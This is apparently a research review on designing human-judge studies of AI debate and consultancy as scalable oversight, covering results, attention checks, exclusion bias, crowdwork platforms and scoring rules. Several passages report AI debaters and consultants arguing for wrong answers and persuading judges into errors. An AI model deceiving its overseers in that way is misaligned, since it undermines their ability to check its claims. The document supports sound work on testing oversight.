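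Carro and colleagues tested Prolific participants on less familiar subjects. Among the 92 who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The individual answers suggest that the debate group's gain was more than a drift back up to the 50 percent that guessing would give, although the group started below that level. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. People who were just guessing again would have switched away from right and wrong answers at about the same rate. That is roughly what happened in consultancy, where 16 of the 39 who started out wrong switched to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who started out right switched to the wrong one.

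The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker. A final gap of nine points between groups of 92 and 80 could easily be due to chance. This debate group was also paid more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy. Some of debate's advantage may have come from the higher pay, if better pay makes people read more carefully.

Consultancy raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. If asked whether the consultant had been useful, they would probably have given a misleadingly positive answer.

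Carro's debate judges improved even though they read a finished transcript and couldn't question anyone. So judges don't always need to ask questions to improve, though Michael and colleagues thought doing so had probably helped theirs. Carro's transcripts had three rounds from each side, written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger debater than GPT-4 was in 2023.

Combining the answers of several crowdworkers helped further. The researchers grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed the question in small online groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after.

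In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), language models argued about stories that the judges couldn't read, as in Michael's experiment. Carro and colleagues report that debate substantially helped human judges there too. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Michael's team saw a similar effect when it replaced GPT-4 with skilled human liars.

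### The results together

| Experiment | Judges | Selection and preparation | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10 contracted annotators | Two strongest left out of the results | Exam and story questions, with a chatbot | Model alone, people alone | Better than both |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Reading test | Story questions | No arguments | No gain |
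| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 Upwork freelancers | Best half of a trial round | Story questions | No arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Mostly experienced debaters, regular feedback | Questions about hidden stories | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 Prolific participants | High approval rate, short training | Law, medicine and Lojban, with a chatbot | Model alone, with or without both arguments | No overall advantage |
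| Rahman and colleagues | 68 Prolific participants | Screened for views on COVID-19 | COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 Prolific participants in debate, 80 in consultancy | High approval rate, native English speakers | Little-known science and technology | Own earlier answers | 41.3% to 57.6% in debate, no gain in consultancy |

The results seem to depend more on what each method was compared with than on who took part. Experiments with crowdworkers both succeeded and failed, as did experiments with participants whom the researchers picked with some care. All three experiments that compared debate with consultancy favoured debate, though Carro's direct comparison is weak. Most experiments that used a harder standard, such as quotations without arguments or a model that is usually right, found no gain.

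None of the seven experiments was designed to compare participant pools, and individual differences would make such a comparison difficult with small groups. In Michael's experiment, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right and the better half each scored at least 90 percent, so several others must have scored well below the average of 84 percent. Another 19 people from the same debating circles might have produced a noticeably different average.

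Rahman and colleagues come closest to varying only the participants, because they put people with mainstream and sceptical views through identical debates and consultancies. Debate finished 15 points ahead of consultancy among the mainstream judges and 5 points ahead among the sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the difference in leads does not show that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

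Mainstream judges became 7.5 points less accurate after a consultancy, while sceptics became 5 points more accurate. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for sceptics. The researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. But both came from Prolific, and a study of only the mainstream judges would have found a lead for debate three times as large as a study of only the sceptics.

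## Which quality checks show that a participant is paying attention?

When crowdworkers do no better with a debate than without one, either the debate didn't help them or they didn't read it. Researchers add checks to distinguish these cases. The best known is the *attention check*, a question with a known correct answer that identifies participants who aren't reading. Other checks test whether participants understood the instructions or put any effort into the task.

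| Check | Example | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "To show that you are reading, choose 'Disagree' here." | Whether the person read that question | Carelessness in the rest of the study |
| Comprehension question | "Could the adviser be arguing for a wrong answer?" | Whether the person understood the rules | Whether they make an effort later |
| Known answer within the task | A debate in which one quotation plainly settles the question | Whether the person reads the debates at all | Whether they keep trying when the debates get hard |
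| Response time | Twenty seconds on a page of 1,000 words | Whether the person had time to read | People who leave the page open and do something else |
| Repeated item | "I talk a lot" and, some pages later, "I rarely talk" | Whether the person's answers are consistent | People who always choose the middle option |
| Open text | "What was the best argument for the answer you rejected?" | Whether the person can describe what they read | Text written by a language model |

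The pair of statements about talking comes from Kay (2025), and the other examples are invented.

### The original attention check

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a check that looks like an ordinary question about sports. The instructions above it tell participants to ignore the question and click on the title instead, so people who skim them fail by ticking some sports. On a printed version, 17.5 percent of students interested in psychology failed, compared with 28.7 percent of those who weren't. When someone supervised a similar group of uninterested students, 14 percent still failed.

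To find out whether failing the check mattered, the researchers asked 213 people how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Half were told the soda came from a fancy resort, and half from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but the full sample, almost half of whom had failed the check, showed no such effect. Those who passed offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, while the answers of those who failed varied widely and showed no reliable difference. Those who failed finished in 153 seconds, compared with 191 for those who passed. They also said they were just as motivated as everyone else, so asking people whether they tried is a poor substitute for a check.

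This evidence is only suggestive, because a direct test of whether the two groups reacted differently to the source of the soda was not statistically significant. A more informative second experiment put the check first and required participants to pass it before continuing. Of the 144 participants, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second try. The people who had initially failed then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else, which showed that they could do the task once they read the instructions. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommended using the check early to make careless people careful, which also avoids losing their data.

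### Does failing a check predict poor data?

Instructed-response items have worked well at screening out careless people in questionnaires, according to Kung et al. (2018). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gordon, who works for Prolific, and Cozzolino (2024) compared several types of check with separate measures of attention. All were strongly related to attention, but the type that researchers use most was poor at separating attentive people from inattentive ones.

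Passing an attention check can be weak evidence that a participant is paying attention. Kay gave 27 pairs of contradictory statements to 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. Someone who agrees with "I talk a lot" should disagree with "I rarely talk", so answers to the two should be negatively correlated, but the correlation was positive for over 96 percent of the pairs. Removing people who failed common attention checks did not fix the problem. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models can also answer typical checks.

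Failing an attention check isn't always strong evidence of inattention either. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* argues that people often skip text that seems unnecessary and still give good answers to the questions that matter. This is especially likely when the check closely resembles the questions around it.

Checks may also change how people behave. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* cites a 2015 experiment by Hauser and Schwarz in which an attention check prompted people to think more systematically about tricky tasks. Judging an adviser who may be lying is one such task. If every judge takes the same check first, the comparison between groups should still be fair, but the judges may be warier than ordinary users.

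### How dropping people can create a false result

In an experiment, the *treatment* is whatever the researchers vary between groups. Suppose they randomly assign 200 judges to read either a long AI debate or a short summary of it, then give everyone an attention check. Each group contains 60 alert people, who are right 80 percent of the time, and 40 tired people, who are right 50 percent of the time. The full transcript is no more helpful than the summary, so both groups average 68 percent. But the transcript wears out the people who were already tired, and 30 of them fail the check, compared with 4 in the summary group. (All these figures are invented.)

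| | Long transcript | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Alert people who pass | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Tired people who pass | 10 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Accuracy of everyone | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy of those who pass | 75.7% | 68.8% |

If the researchers drop everyone who failed the check, the transcript appears to improve accuracy by about 7 points. Random assignment had made the groups alike, but after the exclusions 86 percent of the transcript group are alert, compared with 62.5 percent of the summary group. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Replacing the people who failed wouldn't help either, because their replacements would have to pass the same check.

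Minimum time requirements can cause the same problem. If the two-minute average that Recchia's team required included reading time, careless participants who had to read both arguments first were more likely to stay in the study than those who didn't.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that excluding people who fail a check can bias a comparison even when both groups fail at the same rate. Suppose ten people fail in each group. Those who fail after the transcript are tired, while those who fail after the summary are alert but skimmed it because they found it so simple. The remaining judges would average 70 percent with the transcript and 66.7 percent with the summary, even though there is again no real difference between the two formats.

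Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90 percent chance of working, and that a conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on their group. A *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether participants took in the treatment, then asked if the article had described nuclear weapons as equally, moderately more or much more effective. Some people in the 70 percent group chose the wrong option because they considered the difference large. The original study had dropped everyone who failed the check. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support for a nuclear strike was about as high in the 70 percent group as in the 45 percent group, so the exclusions had made the public look more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

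In another case, excluding participants who failed a check produced support for a hypothesis that was probably false. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so dropping the people who answered wrongly mixed the effect of those beliefs with the effect of the story.

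Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. About a quarter had excluded participants based on events or measurements after the treatment.

### How to exclude people safely

Both teams recommend the simplest remedy, which is to give the checks before random assignment. Suppose an early check removes half of the tired people in the example. The researchers then randomly divide the remaining 160, which puts about 60 alert and 20 tired people in each group, and both groups average 72.5 percent. The comparison is fair, although the result applies only to people who would pass the check.

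Debate and consultancy have different rules. If judges learn only the rules of their own format, they answer comprehension questions after assignment, and the questions may be harder in one group. Researchers can avoid this by teaching everyone both formats before assignment, or by asking only about rules that the formats share.

An early check can't catch people who tire halfway through a transcript. The main analysis should include them anyway, because if long debates exhaust judges until they stop reading, that is a drawback of debate that would also affect future overseers.

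Researchers should also fix their exclusion rules before they see any results. Otherwise, with four checks, they could try dropping people who fail at least one, two, three or all four, and report whichever version looks best. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) recommends separating responses that are almost certainly fraudulent, such as those with impossible completion times, from suspicious ones, and recording the reasons. But a rule fixed in advance can still bias the results. In the example, planning to drop people after the late check would produce the same false 7-point gain.

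Reporting results with and without exclusions would show readers that both groups were at 68 percent before the exclusions and 7 points apart afterwards. Papers should also report how many people failed in each group, since 30 failures in one and 4 in the other is a clear warning.

Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate the range of possible effects on people who would pass the check whichever text they read. In the example, at most 34 of every 100 people would fail after one text or the other, so at least 66 would pass after both. But 70 passed after the transcript and 96 after the summary, and the researchers don't know which of them belong to the 66. Depending on whether the others who passed answered correctly, the transcript could have lowered or raised accuracy among the 66 by as much as 26 points, so with this many exclusions the researchers can't tell whether it helped or harmed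 them.

### When a careful judge is wrong

In an oversight experiment, a judge's wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness, because judges are supposed to lack the relevant knowledge and some of them face a skilled liar.

Dropping judges for low accuracy can also make a useless method look good. Suppose every judge guesses on four two-choice questions, and the researchers drop anyone who gets fewer than three right. About 31 percent of the judges remain, and they average 80 percent accuracy.

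A better approach is to check that judges understand the rules, then give them a few easy cases. Recchia's participants needed to know that the model was usually but not always right. A researcher could ask, "If the model sounds certain, can it still be wrong?" and let people reread the instructions before answering. Before random assignment, the researcher could then give everyone the same short practice round, in which an undisputed quotation settles each debate. These cases should be easy enough that any attentive reader would get them right. If they require skill at weighing arguments, excluding people who fail will leave only good judges in the study.

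Attentive people sometimes make mistakes, so the pass mark affects how many of them are excluded. Suppose careful judges get 95 percent of easy two-option cases right. Requiring four out of four would let through 6 percent of guessers but exclude 19 percent of careful judges. Requiring at least five out of six would let through 11 percent of guessers and exclude 3 percent of careful judges.

Easy cases mixed in with the real ones still help describe the participants, as they did in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Dropping judges who miss them would bring back the problem with late checks.

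### What Prolific lets researchers reject

Researchers can decide for themselves whose answers to analyse, but platforms limit when they can refuse to pay. On Prolific, rejecting a submission means not paying for it. It also counts against the participant, and Prolific removes people who collect too many rejections. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* and its policy on checks allow the following:

| What the participant did | What the researcher may do |
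|---|---|
| Failed attention checks | Reject after one failure in a study under five minutes, or two in a longer study |
| Failed a comprehension check twice | Ask the person to withdraw, but not reject them |
| Finished exceptionally fast | Reject if the total time is at least three standard deviations below the mean |
| Wrote gibberish or a few words instead of a paragraph | Reject |
| Scored badly on the task | Leave the answers out of the analysis, but pay for them |

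The speed rule is often impossible to apply because it depends on the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely the completion times are spread. If the average time is 20 minutes and the standard deviation is 8, the cut-off of three standard deviations below the average is minus 4 minutes. A few people who leave the study open over lunch can raise the standard deviation so much that no one who rushed falls below the cut-off. Prolific also doesn't allow rejection for speeding through a single page.

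Prolific requires an attention check to say exactly what to do, in readable type, without relying on memory. Oppenheimer's original check would probably break these rules, because Prolific wants to test whether people read the question itself rather than the instructions above it. Prolific also accepts absurd statements, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day, as long as the answer scale has no neutral option. Comprehension checks must come at the start, give people at least two chances and let them reread the instructions, and they can't ask for written answers.

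These rules allow checks before random assignment. According to Prolific's *Can I screen participants within my study?*, researchers can screen out anyone who fails two valid attention checks, so a study of five minutes or more needs at least two checks before assignment. Northeastern University warns that wrongly withholding pay from a real participant is an ethical harm, and advises researchers to follow the payment conditions in their consent form.

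## How do Mechanical Turk, Prolific and similar platforms compare?

Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon had stopped accepting new customers two months earlier. In TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI*, Krista Pawloski of the worker advocacy group Turkopticon says the site had been declining for years and that Amazon seemed to be spending less on it.

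Much of what researchers know about crowdworkers comes from Mechanical Turk, though they now have to recruit elsewhere. Hauser, Moss and colleagues report in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022) that by 2016 Mechanical Turk supplied the data for nearly half of the studies in top psychology journals. Some of its problems could also occur on its successors.

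### How the platforms work

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posted a task set its pay. Some workers treated the site as a full-time job. Kauffman, who needed to work from home because of an illness, was one of them (*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, 2026). According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026), Amazon allowed each person one account and prohibited sharing it, but did little to screen workers. Researchers mostly had to rely on approval ratings.

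Prolific has its own pool of participants and vets them before they can choose from its list of studies. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes identity verification and more than 110 other checks. For eligible studies published since 31 March 2026, Prolific also gives researchers credits worth twice the cost of any submission that its software identifies as the work of an AI agent. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that the software misses or people who paste in answers from a chatbot.

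CloudResearch began by helping researchers use Mechanical Turk. Its MTurk Toolkit posted studies there and filtered out workers with a poor record. That marketplace no longer exists, but CloudResearch had already begun to replace the toolkit with Connect, which has its own participants.

In market-research panels, such as those that Qualtrics and CloudResearch's Prime Panels draw on, the panel company invites people already on its lists and decides what to pay them. These panels reach a larger and more varied population than crowdwork platforms do, but they often limit studies to about 20 minutes, and one study may combine people from several suppliers.

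### The bots that turned out to be people

In 2018, researchers noticed a surge of strange answers on Mechanical Turk. Many participants agreed with contradictory statements or typed nonsense into text boxes, and the bad answers seemed to come from a few locations. Researchers suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically to collect the payment, but later investigations, including work by Kennedy and colleagues, pointed to people outside the United States. According to Hauser and colleagues, these people had probably used virtual private networks, which hide a computer's location, to enter surveys meant only for Americans.

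Some researchers still attributed bad data to bots. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that humans had produced less than 3 percent of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes two critics of this conclusion. One of them, the cognitive scientist Justin Sulik, objects that Webb and Tangney counted people who never finished the study and treated failed attention checks as signs of a bot. He expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

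The other critic, Leib Litman, cofounded CloudResearch, which sells protection against bad respondents. He and his colleagues studied Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data. They showed the workers pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant (brinjal in India), and 96 percent gave the Indian name. The workers also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a typical human bias that a program choosing answers at random wouldn't show. When a survey looked like a bot had completed it, Litman's team invited the participant to a video interview and met a person. The team also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts in Facebook posts.

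These studies took place between 2018 and 2023, so they can't show how common AI agents are now. In a 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, the share of respondents who failed tests for such agents ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 40 percent on Mechanical Turk.

Debate experiments need to screen out both programs that click at random and people who can't follow written English, which requires different checks. A puzzle that stops simple programs won't stop a person, and people can get around a location check with a virtual private network. Hauser and colleagues asked participants to describe three simple pictures, chosen because a reverse image search gave wrong results. Only about 60 percent of an ordinary Mechanical Turk sample described them correctly. Language models can now describe pictures too, so a correct description is weaker evidence than it was.

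### Why a high approval rating meant little

A worker's approval rating is useful only if researchers reject bad work, and they rarely do. Many ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold pay, checking answers takes time, and a rejection may punish someone who tried. Hauser and colleagues report that researchers rejected only 0.5 percent of 40 million submissions made through CloudResearch, although studies of data quality usually find that 8 to 12 percent of responses are poor.

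If 10 percent of submissions were poor and researchers never rejected a good one, they would still reject only one poor submission in 20. Someone who submitted only poor work would then have an approval rating of about 95 percent, the usual minimum for taking part in a study.

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested this minimum in 2024 with 1,331 Mechanical Turk workers. Their checks included subtracting 12 from 17 and saying whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Workers with ratings of at least 95 percent failed many of the checks, as did workers recruited with no requirements. In a pilot, about 80 to 85 percent of each group failed at least one check. But "Masters", workers whom Amazon had picked for their past performance, almost never failed one. Of 110 psychology papers from 2024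 that used Mechanical Turk, only one required Masters.

CloudResearch built a different kind of reputation system. It let researchers privately exclude a worker from their future studies without withholding pay, then looked for workers whom several researchers had excluded. It also used test questions and technical signs, such as a foreign location. By 2022 it had approved about 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

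Hauser, Litman and colleagues compared approved workers, blocked workers and an ordinary sample with ratings of at least 95 percent, about 300 people in each group.

| | Approved | Ordinary sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Gave an implausible price for a soda (over $20) | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
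| Admitted looking up answers against instructions | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Left the survey window during those questions | 18.3% | 28.9% | 33.2% |

The soda question came from Oppenheimer's experiment, and one participant answered it with an offer of $780,000. Approved workers offered more for the resort's soda, as expected. The ordinary sample showed a smaller difference, and the blocked workers showed no reliable difference.

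The last two rows matter for experiments in which judges aren't supposed to look anything up. Even among approved workers, far more left the window than admitted looking up an answer, though some may have left for innocent reasons.

Participants who guess also make a real effect harder to detect. In the invented example of 70 percent accuracy with debate and 60 percent with consultancy, researchers needed 356 judges per group. If 30 percent of the judges guess between the two answers, expected accuracy falls to 64 and 57 percent, and researchers need about 765 judges per group. Hauser and colleagues estimated that roughly 30 percent of Mechanical Turk workers are problematic.

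### Comparing the platforms directly

The best-known comparison, *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021), has a conflict of interest because three of its five authors worked for Prolific. The team first asked researchers which aspects of data quality mattered most to them, then measured attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability in two studies with about 4,000 participants in total. Without filters for past performance, only Prolific's participants did well on all measures. With filters, CloudResearch's did well too, but Mechanical Turk's still did badly.

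The second study followed a public dispute. An early version of the paper had suggested that using other platforms might be a misuse of research money, and *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) challenged that claim. CloudResearch's team pointed out that the researchers had turned off many of its filters, and the researchers then added the second study with the filters on. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) later corrected an error in the honesty results and reported that the conclusions did not change.

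This dispute was one reason Douglas, Ewell and Brauer ran the comparison in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023). They had no ties to any platform and took no money from one. They gave the same eight-minute survey to roughly 500 people from each of five sources. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch's Toolkit and Prolific, they paid each participant $0.96 and required an approval rating of at least 95 percent and at least 100 previous surveys.

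| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each | Remembered which video they saw | Surveys in past year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 | 83.5% | 170 |
| CloudResearch's Toolkit | 62.0% | $2.00 | 81.8% | 800 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 | 75.0% | 50 |
| Psychology students | 52.8% | Course credit | 73.0% | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $4.36 | 52.2% | 130 |

Mechanical Turk was the cheapest paid source per participant, at about $1.15 compared with $1.29 on Prolific. Its fee was 20 percent, compared with Prolific's 30 percent. But so few Mechanical Turk participants gave usable data that each usable participant cost more than twice as much as on Prolific. The students were free, but recruiting them took 14 weeks instead of a few days.

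Respondents had to meet strict criteria to count as high quality: fail at most one of five attention checks, spend at least three minutes on the survey, have a location that no other participant shared, write sensible text and say that their own data were good. Almost half of the Mechanical Turk sample failed the location test. Some of them may have been hiding behind the same server, but others may have been neighbours, so the 26.4 percent counted as high quality could be too low.

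The five sources rank in the same order on the video question, which was not part of this definition. Participants watched one of three 75-second videos and later picked its description from three options. If everyone who didn't remember guessed, about 28 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample remembered the video, compared with about 75 percent on Prolific. Participants in oversight experiments have to take in much more than a 75-second video.

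A recent comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues, as summarised by Cohen and colleagues, found that Prolific and CloudResearch (including Connect) had better data but less representative participants than Lucid, a market-research panel. Mechanical Turk did badly on both. For debate judges, careful reading probably matters more than representativeness. A panel may be the better choice for a baseline that claims to describe adults in general, but panels can be skewed too, and the average age of the Qualtrics sample in Douglas's study was 64.

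Cohen and colleagues published a comparison of six platforms in April 2026, but it uses data from 2021 and concerns differences between younger and older participants. They kept only people who had passed the attention checks, so the comparison isn't a good guide to how many inattentive participants a researcher should expect.

Comparisons of these platforms go out of date quickly. An earlier study by Peer and colleagues found no difference in data quality between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In July 2021, a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money, and so many joined that they skewed its participant pool. By the summer of 2025, the two platforms differed widely in suspected language-model use, which Xu and Malkin put at under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk.

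### Long sessions and experienced participants

Many market-research panels don't allow sessions as long as Recchia's experiment, which took about 65 minutes. Prolific suits long studies better because participants see the expected time and pay before they agree to take part.

A drawback of experienced participants is that they have learned how studies work. In Douglas's comparison, the typical participant from CloudResearch's Toolkit had taken 800 surveys in the past year, more than two a day. Hauser and colleagues warn that workers learn to pass attention checks because researchers keep reusing the same ones. They argue that inexperienced participants are no rarer among approved workers than elsewhere online, but Douglas's figures suggest that they were rarer among approved workers than on Prolific.

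Participants' past experience is a particular concern in oversight studies. Someone who has judged debates before may know that the advisers often lie, and may even remember the answer to a reused question. Experience isn't always a problem, since future overseers will presumably have plenty. But if a study claims to show how people judge their first debate, the researchers should exclude anyone who took part in earlier rounds and ask the rest whether they have been in similar studies elsewhere.

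Switching platforms doesn't guarantee new participants. Cohen and colleagues had to remove two people who completed the whole study through both Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch's Toolkit. Douglas and colleagues could prevent this because the two services shared worker IDs, but they couldn't stop the same person from also signing up through Prolific.

### Screening for education or profession

Platforms make it easy to invite only people who report a certain degree or job, but checking a participant's identity doesn't confirm that the report is true. Some participants give false answers. In Douglas's survey, 11 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample said they had red-blue colour-blindness, which doesn't exist, compared with about 1 percent of the Prolific sample.

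When few participants belong to a group, even a small share of false claims can outnumber the real members. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10,000 participants, of whom 100 are chemists, and 3 percent of the others falsely claim to be. A researcher who invited everyone claiming to be a chemist would reach 100 real chemists and 297 impostors.

Researchers can reduce the temptation to lie by asking about jobs in a separate short survey, with a long list of options and no hint about which one leads to more work. Researchers running a sandwiching study can use the same survey to find people who have *not* studied the subject, since people have the same incentive to lie if the invitation says that only non-chemists qualify.

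## How should participants be paid to answer carefully and truthfully?

Pay tempts some people to lie to get into a study, and it also affects how participants answer. Researchers want participants to read carefully and report honestly what they think and how sure they are. Some payment schemes that encourage careful reading also encourage participants to overstate their confidence.

The simplest scheme is flat pay, a fixed fee or hourly rate that doesn't depend on the answers. Researchers can add a bonus for each correct answer, as Parrish and colleagues did on Mechanical Turk, or a threshold bonus for participants whose work reaches a set standard. Researchers can also tie pay to the probability that a participant gives to the right answer.

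Suppose a judge chooses answer A and believes it has a 70 percent chance of being right. The judge must also state a probability for A. The table gives the average reward the judge can expect from three different statements. (The amounts are invented.)

| Reward | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay of £1 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| £1 if the chosen answer is right | £0.70 | £0.70 | £0.70 |
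| £1 times the probability given to the right answer | £0.50 | £0.58 | £0.66 |
| £1 if the right answer was given at least 90% | £0 | £0 | £0.70 |
| Logarithmic score | −1.00 | −0.88 | −1.10 |

The first two schemes give the judge no reason to lie about the probability or to think hard about it. The next two reward exaggeration. Saying 70 percent is the judge's best choice only under the logarithmic score.

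### Why a logarithmic score rewards honesty

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment or score under which reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to whichever answer turned out to be right. If a judge believes that A is right with probability q but states p, the expected score is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

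As the judge's stated probability p increases, the expected score changes at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), where q is the judge's belief. The rate is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when the judge states what they actually believe.

The table uses logarithms to base 2, so a judge who says 50 percent scores −1 whichever answer is right. A judge who gives 90 percent to the wrong answer scores −3.32, and one who gives it 99 percent scores −6.64. A judge who gives it 100 percent scores minus infinity, which can't be converted into a payment. One solution is to accept only probabilities between 1 and 99 percent and add a fixed amount. With £7 plus £1 per point, the judge would always earn at least 36p. But the honest judge in the table would earn £6.12 on average, only 12p more than someone who said 50 percent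 without reading anything.

Paying a bonus only for scores above a threshold can reward dishonest answers, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge answers four questions, is 70 percent sure each time and gets £6 if the average base-2 logarithmic score is above −0.4. An honest judge can't win, because even four right answers at 70 percent average only −0.51. A judge who claims to be 90 percent sure each time wins if all four answers are right, which happens 24 percent of the time, so exaggerating earns £1.44 on average. The exaggeration carries no financial risk because the judge would get no bonus by answering honestly.

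### How Michael and colleagues scored their judges

Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who stops at 80 percent confidence after three extra rounds gets −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47 if the favoured answer is right and −2.32 − 0.15 = −2.47 if it is wrong. If the judge really has an 80 percent chance of being right, the expected score is −0.87.

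The penalty was there because debaters could quote the whole story if the judge let them continue long enough. Another round is worth the penalty when the judge expects it to improve the first part of the score by more than 0.05. Suppose the judge is at 80 percent and thinks the next round is equally likely to raise this figure to 90 or lower it to 70. The expected improvement is 0.047, so the judge should stop. If the figure could move to 95 or 65 instead, the expected improvement is 0.11, so the judge should continue. The three earlier penalties don't affect this decision because the judge has already incurred them.

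The researchers chose 0.05 after calculating that a judge at 90 percent would benefit from another round even if it added only two points of confidence. But another round can also lower confidence. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, a judge at 90 percent needs to expect a change of between seven and eight points in either direction to make the round worthwhile. Judges often stopped too early anyway, perhaps because the time and effort of another round weren't included in the formula.

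No money depended on this score. Judges received hourly pay and competed on a leaderboard that ranked them by average score. Debaters also had leaderboards, and their score was based on the probability the judge gave to their answer. Their score included no penalty for debate length, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to argue badly to end the debate sooner.

The score also reflects failings that accuracy does not measure. Judges were right in 74 percent of consultancies with human consultants, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had said 50 percent at the start and stopped. The penalty for length accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. A judge who said 74 percent every time, and was right that often, would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. In debates between humans, the average score was −0.89.

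Even in those debates, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time. Someone with an 88 percent chance of being right who says 95 percent scores about 0.05 points lower on average than if they had said 88 percent, which equals the penalty for one extra round. Saying 99 percent lowers the average score by 0.28. The leaderboard could have contributed to this overconfidence, but overconfidence is common, so the leaderboard may not be the cause. A judge who cares only about coming first has the same reason to gamble as someone trying to reach a threshold.

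### Do bonuses make people more accurate?

Recchia and colleagues tested a threshold bonus in an oversight experiment. They told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus on top of the basic £18.16. The bonus depended on a language model's score rather than on the participants' own answers. The researchers had the model imitate each participant's way of questioning while it tried 72 similar questions, on which it normally scored 75 percent. A participant would get the bonus if the imitation raised the model's score by at least ten percentage points.

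Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how well their confidence matched it. No one earned the £6, although one person with unusually long conversations came within a fraction of a point of the threshold. This is weak evidence against bonuses in general, because participants couldn't tell how close they were to the threshold, and more effort on their own four questions would have helped only if it produced a strategy that a model could copy.

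*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, higher incentives had no effect on average performance, though they often made results less variable. The review counted studies instead of combining their data, so it may have missed small effects. Money was more likely to help when researchers introduced a bonus than when they increased an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth also cite a review by Bonner, Young and Hastie that found little systematic difference between flat pay, pay per item, quotas and tournaments.

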